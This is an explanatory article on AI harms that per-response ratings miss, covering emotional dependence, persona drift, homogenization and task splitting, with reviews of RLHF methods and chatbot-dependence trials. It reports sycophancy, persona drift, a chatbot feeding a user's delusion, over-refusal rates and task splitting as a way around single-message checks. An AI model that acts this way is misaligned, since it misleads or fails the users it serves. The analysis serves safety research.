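# Harms Invisible at the Level of a Single AI Response

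## What is judged when an AI response is rated?

Developers of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude look for harm mainly by reading the assistant's messages one at a time and asking, for example, whether each one insults someone or explains how to make a weapon. This catches many harms, but others only become visible when someone reads many messages together, because each message looks acceptable by itself. A person can come to rely on an assistant so heavily that friendships or duties suffer (emotional dependence). An assistant can gradually depart from its trained character during a long conversation (persona drift). People who use the same assistant may come to write and think more alike (homogenization), and someone with bad intentions can split a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless (task splitting).

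A response is one message from the assistant. A turn is one user message and the response to it, and a session is one continuous conversation. A trajectory is the ordered history of turns and sessions between one person and an assistant.

### How ratings train an assistant

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent, but does not ensure that it follows instructions or avoids abusive language. Developers therefore add a second stage, called post-training. Most later work builds on the three-step outline in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

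First, the team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors also served as raters, meaning people (or, in later work, models) whose scores train or test an assistant. Second, a rater ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. The team used the rankings to train a preference model, which the paper calls a reward model, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Third, the assistant wrote responses to new prompts, the preference model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

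The number has a precise meaning. If two responses to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The scores therefore predict which response raters would pick, though raters in this project agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures the preferences of their raters and researchers. They also note that the raters had not written the customers' prompts, so a rater could misjudge what the customer wanted.

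An assistant trained this way will pick up any habit that raters reward, including bad ones. The best-known candidate is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. If raters even slightly prefer flattering answers, the preference model will learn that preference and training will strengthen it. One flattering answer may do little damage, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading of events, and over several sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story. The paper presents this as an illustration of a risk and does not claim that it happens with every system.

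### Turning a harm into a question a rater can answer

A ranking records which answer a rater preferred but not why. Developers wanted more specific judgments about safety, and they found early on that asking raters whether an output was "harmful" worked poorly. Ouyang and colleagues at first had raters mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how the text would eventually be used. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

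Later that year DeepMind took the same approach much further with Sparrow, a research chatbot that could look up facts on the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for it. They based most of the rules on published catalogues of the harms that language models can do, and drew the four about helpfulness, such as staying on topic, from common failures of the model they started with. They kept each rule short so that a rater could understand it without any other context. Four others came from a concern in the literature that people who take a chatbot for a person may rely on it too much. These included "Do not build a relationship to the user" and a ban on claiming to have feelings or opinions. The four rules cover things a chatbot might write that make over-reliance more likely, which a rater can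 see in a response, but they don't mention over-reliance, the actual harm.

A per-response rule is one that a rater can apply to a single response, and the case for such rules is partly practical. Glaese and colleagues compared raters who judged specific rules with raters who judged one general rule against harmful statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one. A classifier trained on the specific rules also predicted violations better from the same amount of data. The general rule was still useful, because in at least 19 of 566 conversations where people looked for any kind of harm, they found some that no specific rule covered. After training, their model, Sparrow, broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so.

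Two years later OpenAI handed much of the checking to a model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgmental language about the user's request. A second language model, the grader, estimated how likely each statement was to be true. The estimates $\phi_i$, each with a fitted weight $w_i$, then went on top of the ordinary preference score for a prompt $p$ and response $c$:

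$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{preference}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

The team split the policy up because language models classify one narrow point more accurately than they apply a long policy. The largest grader agreed with human labels on about 94% of the statements, and the researchers had to label only 518 responses by hand. In human evaluations, an assistant trained on human safety ratings gave no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of harmless requests. An assistant trained with rule-based rewards made each kind of error about 3% of the time. On a measure combining both error types, it scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the assistant trained on human ratings.

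Graders of this kind have since spread well beyond safety. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) traces the path from human preferences to AI feedback, then to automatic checks for mathematics and code, and then to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, for open-ended tasks that can't be checked automatically. In the usual formula, given in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the grader marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for a question about headaches might give 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for listing likely causes and minus 2 for naming a drug dose. A response that explains when to see a doctor and names a dose, but lists no causes, would earn (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375.

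In *Autorubric* (2026), grading with this method cost about $12 for 50 training steps, with 402 prompts and roughly seven criteria per prompt. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then slipped back. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the responses still failed some criteria about content and facts. Even for single responses, then, a rising score can come in large part from better presentation.

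Alongside the rubrics, the large developers now publish long statements of how their assistants should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) replaced an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations, because the company believes a model generalises better when it is given reasons as well as rules, though a few absolute prohibitions remain. According to the accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, the Claude models use the document to produce training material, including conversations, model answers and "rankings of possible responses". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with commentary set apart. To test whether models follow it, OpenAI researchers wrote prompts and rubrics for each part of the document with help from GPT-5, then checked that the rubrics agreed with human verdicts on sample responses. The document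 also contains commitments that no rater could confirm from a response. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* points to those about the company's own intentions, for instance to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

### What the rater has in view

Published methods differ in how much of a conversation the rater sees and which part of it the rater scores.

| Method | What the rater or grader reads | What receives the score |
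|---|---|---|
| Rankings, Ouyang and colleagues | One prompt and four to nine alternative responses | Each response |
| Preferences, Glaese and colleagues | The dialogue so far and several candidates for the next message | The next message |
| Rules, Glaese and colleagues | A whole short dialogue and one rule | The dialogue: did the assistant break the rule anywhere in it? |
| Rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues | A conversation that ends with a user's message, one reply to it, and the statements to check | The reply |
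| Rubrics, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* | One query, one response and one criterion | The response |

Sparrow's rule ratings cover the most of a conversation, since a rater could mark a violation at any point in the dialogue. But the dialogues were short, and most of the raters were paid testers who had just tried to provoke a violation. Training then rewarded Sparrow for one message at a time. Raters made 2,555 judgements on the rule against building a relationship and found violations in 28% of them. This is useful evidence about what the chatbot would write to a stranger, but these ratings could not capture an attachment that takes months to form.

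A rater may also see the earlier turns of a conversation without judging them. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, give the example of the sentence "They should all be killed", which sounds vicious until one reads the previous sentence, about experiments with a bug in them. The earlier text helps a rater interpret the last message, but the rater still judges only that message. Li and colleagues point out that if assessors label only the final answer, the result is not evidence that the system is safe for sustained use, even when the sample contains several turns.

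Safety tests have mostly had the same narrow scope as training. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews finding that most safety evaluations judge individual responses to prompts written by researchers. Evaluators who used several turns or human participants often assumed a malicious user, which leaves out ordinary people who talk to the assistant a lot. Outsiders can't easily establish how closely any of this matches the training of today's commercial assistants, because the companies publish their principles in far more detail than their procedures.

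### Where each harm shows

Persona drift becomes visible over the turns of a single session. Suppose someone asks an assistant for help with a ghost story, and they trade passages all evening. By the fiftieth turn, the assistant is answering ordinary questions in the ghost's voice and insisting that it is trapped. Each response follows naturally from the one before, so a rater who compared only neighbouring messages might never find where it went wrong. The full transcript would reveal the change, so a standard applied to the whole conversation could in principle catch it.

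Detecting emotional dependence usually requires a longer record. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply passes the standard safety tests, but the student's decisions and attachments gradually shift. The harm appears across sessions, and part of it lies outside the chat, in the friends the student no longer calls. Even a complete record may not show the cause. Li and colleagues note that when users become more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it, or both.

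In task splitting, someone divides a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary. For example, over three days someone might use one account to ask for a polite notice telling bank customers to confirm their details, a second to ask how quickly a same-day transfer clears, and a third to ask for phrases that older people find reassuring. Office workers ask for such things all the time, but together the answers would help someone defraud pensioners. Because the requests may come from several accounts, reading any one user's full history would not necessarily reveal the harm.

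Homogenization becomes visible when responses to different users are compared. If a thousand people ask for a wedding toast and each gets a warm, competent one built around much the same joke, the guests at any one wedding have no reason to complain. Detecting the sameness requires an aggregate criterion, which is a standard applied to many conversations or users together, such as a measure of how varied the toasts are.

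Researchers drew part of this distinction before chatbots were in wide use. Rauh and colleagues call a harm an instance harm when a single output or interaction is harmful by itself, and a distributional harm when outputs are harmful in aggregate. In their example, the phrase "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but a model may do harm overall if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context doesn't specify one. Thirteen of the 17 benchmarks they examined measured distributional harms, mostly by comparing how a model treats different social groups. The texts were typically short.

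Glaese and colleagues applied the distinction to their own chatbot, Sparrow. They point out that a chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes in every message and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. They also measured how often the model relied on stereotypes, on a scale from 0 (even-handed) to 1 (always stereotyped). On one test of gender and occupation, the score rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10, after the training that had made Sparrow better at following its rules.

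Homogenization fits the 2022 definition of a distributional harm well. The other three harms fit it less well, because Rauh and colleagues had in mind many independent outputs whose order doesn't matter. Shuffling a thousand wedding toasts, for example, doesn't change how alike they are. In the ghost-story session, each response depends on the ones before it, so shuffling the turns would hide the drift. The three requests about bank customers could arrive in any order, but they aren't independent, because they are all part of one person's plan, which can't be seen in the text of any single request.

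## Why do rules about single responses miss some harms?

Developers usually sum up a batch of ratings as a total or an average. If an assistant has given $N$ responses, and $s(p_i, c_i)$ is the score for response $c_i$ to prompt $p_i$, the average is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(p_i, c_i)$$

If each score depends on only one prompt and one response, the average score stays the same when the same exchanges happen in a different order or with different people. The harm, however, may change. If two histories have the same average and only one of them hurts somebody, any pass mark on the average will either pass both or fail both.

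### Same scores, different outcomes

Suppose a man asks an assistant how to transfer his savings into an investment fund and whether the fund is sound. The assistant answers both questions accurately and clearly warns him about the fund. He keeps his savings if he asks about soundness first, but if he asks about the transfer first, his money is gone before he gets the warning. A rater who scores each exchange separately gives both conversations the same average score.

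The order of turns matters in everyday tasks too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which describes a platform for testing how AI affects people, cites research showing that an assistant's early assumptions can persist across turns and spoil its later work. The same wrong assumption would do much less damage if the assistant made it in the last turn.

Harm can also depend on how responses are distributed among people. Imagine 300 messages, each reassuring someone that a partner's silence probably means nothing. If 300 people get one each, that is ordinary kindness, but if one person gets all 300 in a month, the messages may be taking the place of a conversation with the partner. Rowell (2012), in *Allocating Pollution*, points out that when harm from pollution is not proportional to exposure, distributing the same total exposure differently across a population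 changes the total harm. If person $u$ receives $n_u$ messages and $f$ gives the harm from that many, the total harm is $\sum_u f(n_u)$. When $f$ is a straight line through zero, the distribution of messages doesn't affect the total. But if harm grew with the square of the number, 300 people with one message each would suffer 300 units in total, and one person with 300 messages would suffer 90,000. The square is only an illustration, and the distribution can matter whenever $f$ is curved.

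Even if harm rises in a straight line with exposure, the outcome also depends on how easily each person is hurt. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which more social media use went with better momentary wellbeing for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

Rearranging the same responses does not reveal homogenization, so we have to compare different responses that earn the same score. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a public debate with two sides, X and Y. One assistant gives all of them a fair, well-written case for X. Another gives half of them a case for X and the other half a case for Y, all equally fair and well written. A rater scoring each response on its own would give all 2,000 the same score, so the two assistants have the same average.

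Suppose 500 of the people favoured each side beforehand, and a fair case for the opposing side changes the minds of 4% of those who read it. With the first assistant, all 500 supporters of Y read the case for X and 20 of them switch, so the group ends up 520 to 480 for X. If the second assistant divides its two cases evenly among each side's supporters, ten people switch in each direction and the group stays at 500 each. In a close national referendum, the first assistant could decide the result even though each of its answers was fair.

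Requiring every response to present both sides would be a better rule for this debate, because each response would then contain the balance that only the whole set had before. It would work less well for someone preparing for a debating contest, who wants only one side, or for a wedding toast, which has no opposing side. Two-sided summaries can also give everybody the same arguments and leave out the same ones.

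Training on such scores tends to produce the first assistant. If raters even slightly prefer the case for X, an assistant gets the highest average score by making that case every time. If they rate the two cases equally, varying the answer doesn't raise the average. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that trained models reuse a small set of high-scoring responses. It proposes training several versions of a model differently and choosing one for each request by weighted random selection, which is roughly how the second assistant could work.

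### What the rater cannot see

A rater who judges one response can miss a harm for three separate reasons. The rater may not see the earlier turns (the history gap). Each step toward the harm may be too small to cross any sensible threshold (the threshold gap). A set of responses may have a harmful property that no single response in it has (the set gap). Showing the rater the whole conversation so far closes the history gap and narrows the threshold gap, but doesn't affect the set gap.

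Rules about single responses ignore the rest of the conversation, which is the easiest gap to understand and fix. In the conversations that *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* examined, some assistants were supportive at first but began making decisions for users or overstepping in the relationship when users pressed for firmer advice or more reassurance. Reading the full conversations revealed this change, as well as early failures that someone reading only a later, more careful message would have missed.

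*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports tests of models that researchers had altered to behave harmfully, using both 2,044 single-turn prompts and longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the unaltered model's safety scores stayed high, while the altered models' scores fell significantly after the second turn. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed that fall. Because the researchers made these models harmful on purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary assistants get worse in this way.

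A rater who has the conversation history can still miss gradual drift if they ask only whether the latest step is acceptable. Suppose a rater measures how far each response moves an assistant from its trained character and rejects any move of more than five points. An assistant that moves one point further from that character each turn passes every check and is 50 points away after 50 turns. The rater can catch this by comparing the latest response with the first one, and a conversation-level criterion (a standard applied to the whole conversation) can require that comparison.

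Emotional dependence is harder to catch with rules about single responses because the change happens in the person. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for their users' wellbeing, reports that the families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. These accounts cover only cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how many heavy users come to no harm, but they suggest that a search for one bad message would often fail.

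Some of the damage may appear only after the conversation is over. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which one group of people made decisions with advice from an AI and another group worked alone. The advice was right in most cases but consistently wrong for one class of cases. Both groups then worked without help. On the class where the AI had been wrong, people who had used it made errors 26% of the time, against 1% for the others. On the remaining cases they made almost no errors, against about 2% for the others. They seem to have learned the AI's way of deciding, including its mistake. A rater checking accuracy could have caught the bad advice at the time, so this harm did not come from acceptable responses. But the later errors happened after people had stopped using the AI, so a transcript of its responses would not contain them.

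Reading more of one conversation does not narrow the set gap. A rater who reads one person's entire conversation with the first assistant in the debate example still sees one fair case for X. Only an aggregate criterion, such as a measure of variety across users, would reveal the slant.

There is a limit to the argument, because it covers only scores that depend on a response and its prompt. Let $H(c_1, \dots, c_N)$ be the total harm done by a series of responses, with no harm when there are no responses. Then

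$$H(c_1,\dots,c_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[H(c_1,\dots,c_i) - H(c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})\big]$$

If each response is scored by the harm it adds to everything before it, the scores sum to the harm of the whole series. Scores for single responses can therefore capture any harm, provided the scorer takes account of every earlier response, including those to other users. But the scorer must already know how to measure the harm of the whole series, which is the difficult part.

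One simpler shortcut multiplies the reward for each answer by its average difference from the other answers in the same batch. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can rank a much worse model above a nearly ideal one that varies little. Suppose the difference between two answers is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise. A model that always gives the same perfect answer, worth 1, then scores 0, while a model that chooses at random between two poor answers, each worth 0.4, scores about 0.2.

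### Rare failures that add up

People sometimes confuse these harms with a simpler problem, which is that small failure rates grow over long use. Suppose an assistant has a 0.1% chance of giving a plainly bad response in any turn, and that turns are independent. The chance of at least one bad response in 200 turns is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. A developer who wanted to bring that down to 1% would need a failure rate of about one in 20,000 turns. Testing can easily miss the problem, since a sample of 1,000 responses from this assistant would contain no failures at all about 37% of the time.

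This is a serious problem, but per-response rules are suited to it because each bad response is bad by itself and a rater who saw it would recognise it. The remedy is to test more responses and lower the failure rate. In the debate example, by contrast, the failure rate is already zero, and testing more responses would only confirm that.

The harm also depends on whether failures are independent. If a million people each have 200 turns with this assistant, it gives about 200,000 bad responses. If the failures are independent, they reach about 181,000 people. If one bad response makes the next more likely, so that failures come in runs of 20, the average failure rate is the same but the failures reach at most 10,000 people, who fare much worse.

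Li and colleagues argue that accumulation involves more than a count of small failures. Repeating a claim can make it seem more credible, and a request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Facts that someone mentioned separately, for different tasks, can reveal more when combined. Later responses can also help the user by correcting earlier mistakes. Some harms that build up slowly can also be detected in single messages. When ChatGPT encouraged a Canadian man, Allan Brooks, in a delusion over a very long conversation, message-by-message checks of the transcripts flagged problems.

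### What stricter rules would cost

The obvious proposal is to make the per-response rules stricter. The assistant could reassure users less, since reassurance can feed dependence, and decline to answer a harmless-looking question if it might be part of a fraud.

Rules about single responses miss some harms because the response often contains nothing that separates the harmful case from the harmless one. Suppose that one in every 10,000 people who ask how quickly a same-day bank transfer clears is planning to rob a pensioner. A rule that refuses to answer the question stops that person and turns away 9,999 others. If everyone uses the same words, even a better rater can't tell them apart, so any rule based on the text must refuse harmful and harmless requests at the same rate. In practice the wording often differs a little, which lets a good rater do somewhat better.

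Where the text does reveal the harm, a model can be both safe and helpful, and strictness is a poor guide to safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They measured how often each one refused harmless requests and how often it produced unsafe content in answer to toxic ones. The two rates had almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.03). These are some of the results on a test made of harmless prompts that look risky and a smaller number of toxic ones:

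| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and was still far less safe than Qwen, which refused fewer than one in a hundred. Llama-3-8B declined to help someone plan a website for debate about free speech. When another person said they were proud of being Jewish, it refused to write anything discriminatory. The prompts were chosen to look risky, and the models are well behind today's best, so ordinary users of current assistants should see fewer refusals. But the models made a familiar mistake, reacting to a word or topic when the user meant no harm.

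Sometimes a developer knowingly accepts a rule that blocks many harmless questions. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because it judged that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. People with that aim can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately included a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. After several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the automatic filter's rules and retrained it, which cut diverted biology questions by about 85% in its tests. The change helped people asking about symptoms or lab results a great deal. It helped professional researchers in virology or toxicology much less, because their legitimate questions closely resemble the dangerous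 ones, and the company's solution for them is to check who is asking.

OpenAI faced a similar tradeoff with emotional harms. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes CEO Sam Altman saying the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. A strict rule against warmth would also deprive lonely people of some relief. Li and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, at least temporarily.

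Stricter rules would probably make homogenization worse. Each new rule removes some of the responses an assistant may give. If fewer wedding toasts are acceptable, for example, the toasts it writes will be more alike.

### An older idea about harm

Long before chatbots, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1984) analysed a similar kind of harm, which he called accumulative harm, in *Harm to Others*, a book about when the law may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, gives Feinberg's definition as harm that many people's actions cause together, although no one person's action would have been enough to cause it. Car exhaust is the standard example, because no single car emits enough to make anybody ill but the traffic of a whole city can.

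Kernohan concluded that pollution regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests, because he thought the language of individual rights was adequate for a single source but inadequate when no single polluter has harmed anyone. An AI assistant falls somewhere between these cases. The 1,000 cases for X all come from one company's product, so the company is more like a factory than like one driver among thousands, and it could count its outputs. But users also contribute, by coming back or by assembling the pieces of a split task themselves.

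In a later book, Kernohan extended the comparison to culture. He argued that an oppressive culture spreads false assumptions about who deserves what, and that this "cultural pollution" is diffuse and goes unnoticed. Homogenization is also hard to notice, but it can happen without oppressing anyone, as when a thousand wedding toasts sound alike.

Some philosophers doubt that a single contribution is ever harmless. If harm begins when a total crosses some line, then one contribution must push it across, and each has a small chance of being that one. Others reply that some harms have no sharp line. Whoever is right, a rater would struggle to apply the argument. Even if a reassuring message carries a small expected harm, the rater can't tell from its text whether the reader is near the line, and penalizing every message equally leads back to the blanket strictness that serves harmless users so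 badly.

Li and colleagues apply this idea to AI safety in what they call the trajectory neglect thesis. They argue that people concerned with safety underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. An investigator can copy and examine a dangerous answer, but a user's gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement leaves no comparable record. Such harms are also harder to measure, since researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. An average can hide a group of people who are doing badly, and poorly designed searches for such groups produce false alarms.

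The reordering argument supports the thesis's warning against treating a clean sample of responses as proof that long-term use is safe. The thesis is not that slow harms matter more than catastrophic ones. Neither the argument nor the paper, which argues a position and reports no experiment of its own, shows how much harm goes unnoticed.

Li and colleagues add the caveat that repetition is not itself harm. Repetition helps people learn, and good advice is supposed to change what they believe and do. To call a trajectory harmful, an assessor must therefore name a bad outcome and examine whether use of the assistant contributed to it. Two people might each talk to an assistant for an hour every evening, one to practise Spanish and the other to go over the same quarrel again. They would send about the same number of messages, but that number would not show whether either of them was worse off.

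## Do chatbots make people emotionally dependent on them?

To show that chatbots cause emotional dependence, researchers would have to establish that people become attached, that their relationships, wellbeing or obligations suffer, and that the chatbot is responsible. In experiments, warmer chatbots made people somewhat more attached within a month but changed average wellbeing little. People who use chatbots most tend to be lonelier, but nobody has fully separated any effect of chatbots on loneliness from the tendency of lonely people to seek them out.

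### How attachment could build up

Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city asks an assistant to help her write to her landlord, and mentions that she knows nobody there. The assistant responds sympathetically and suggests that she join a local club. The next night she tells it about her day. It answers at once, takes her side and remembers the landlord. A month later she brings it most of her worries, and when a colleague invites her to dinner she doesn't feel much need to go.

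Research summarised by Harvard suggests that AI companions appeal to people because they offer instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection, which human relationships rarely offer together. Stanford (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which people who asked an agreeable AI about personal disputes became surer that they were right and less empathetic, yet still preferred the agreeable AI.

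Few people plan to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 American adults who used general assistants this way, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and moved on to personal matters, often without noticing. One recalled realising it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Many used the assistant because therapy cost too much or because they didn't want to burden their friends. Vecchione and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and others, in which long exposure to flattering AI was associated with less satisfaction with human company. If that happens often, reliance on chatbots would reinforce itself, because people who enjoy human company less have more reason to go back to the chatbot.

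A rater would probably approve every response in the woman's story, since each one is kind and the advice about the club is what a careful friend would say. An assistant that told her it had missed her would break a rule like Sparrow's ban on building a relationship, but this one never says that. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes the same difficulty at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers are looking for the right moment to intervene in attachments that may begin with harmless encouragement.

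### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. They wrote 25 questions, such as whether the assistant had called the user "honey" or whether the user was seeking support, and a language model answered them for each conversation without any person reading it.

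The main analysis covered people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode. It compared a random sample of them with heavy users, meaning anyone who had been among the 1,000 most active voice users on any one day. Emotional content was more common among the heavy users but very unevenly spread. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never showed any given sign of it. In the top tenth the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

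The team also gave both groups a short survey and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The two groups answered similarly, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. People chose whether to answer, so the replies may not represent everyone.

For most heavy users, emotional use stayed flat or fell over time, although the simplest account of attachment predicts that it will deepen. Phang and colleagues fitted a trend line for each person with at least 14 days of use. Emotional use rose for a small group, but the researchers could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the increase.

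They also warn that averages may hide effects on so few people, and that harm from repeated use "may not occur within a single conversation". Some of it may be undetectable from the chats. OpenAI has since estimated how many of its users show signs of attachment and added emotional reliance to its safety tests.

### The four-week trial

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was an experiment that asked people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and expressive voice. They also randomly assigned what people talked about. Some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped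 technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. That made nine groups of roughly 100 people.

The participants filled in four questionnaires:

- loneliness, scored from 1 to 4
- time spent with family and friends, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, which covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing it
- problematic use, from 1 to 5, which covers compulsive use with bad consequences

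The table gives the differences in final scores after the researchers adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. A dash means they reported no significant difference.

| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice | More daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
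| Socialising with people | – | – | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The first three columns compare groups, and the differences are small, at most about a tenth of a point. The last column is a slope, so its size can't be compared with the others. It shows that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but the participants chose how much time to spend. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes this link as a correlation.

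In the same trial, Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.217 between time spent with the chatbot and change in socialising, which means that time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change between people. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so some of the heavy users were already seeing fewer people before the trial began.

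Even the comparisons between randomly assigned groups are harder to interpret than they seem, because the version people received affected how long they used it. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Six minutes a day was typical for the engaging voice but high for typing to ChatGPT, so adjusting for time compares typical engaging-voice users with unusually keen text users. This may be part of why text looks worse.

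The benefits of voice also faded with longer use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than heavy users of text. Surprisingly, heavy users who discussed impersonal topics were more dependent than those who chose their own topics. The impersonal conversations were mostly requests for advice, explanations and ideas, so a person may come to rely on a chatbot without confiding in it.

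Fang and colleagues also classified each chatbot message, which provides the most direct evidence on what a per-response rule would miss. The text version's messages were the most considerate. About 47% were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and 23% reminded the user of the value of human connection. Only 3% ignored the user's boundaries, compared with 14% for the engaging voice. A rater would have ranked the text version first, yet after the adjustment for time, its users reported more dependence than users of either voice.

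The trial has several limitations. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season could have caused the slight falls in average loneliness and socialising over the month. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Use was also light, averaging 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After a week the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants had little dependence for the chatbot to change.

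### Trials that changed the chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested warmth directly in a larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion and claimed experiences of their own, while the colder ones were formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

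Warmer models made people more attached. On 100-point scales, people with the warmer models were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. They also expressed more interest in future AI companionship. The effect was strongest at a warmth setting of about 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28.

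People enjoyed the chatbots less over time but grew more attached to them. In the first session they rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, while their sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this with other kinds of dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

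The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether each person's liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. If both trends were random noise, about a quarter of people would land in each group, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When warm models were combined with emotional topics, it was one more person for every 11.

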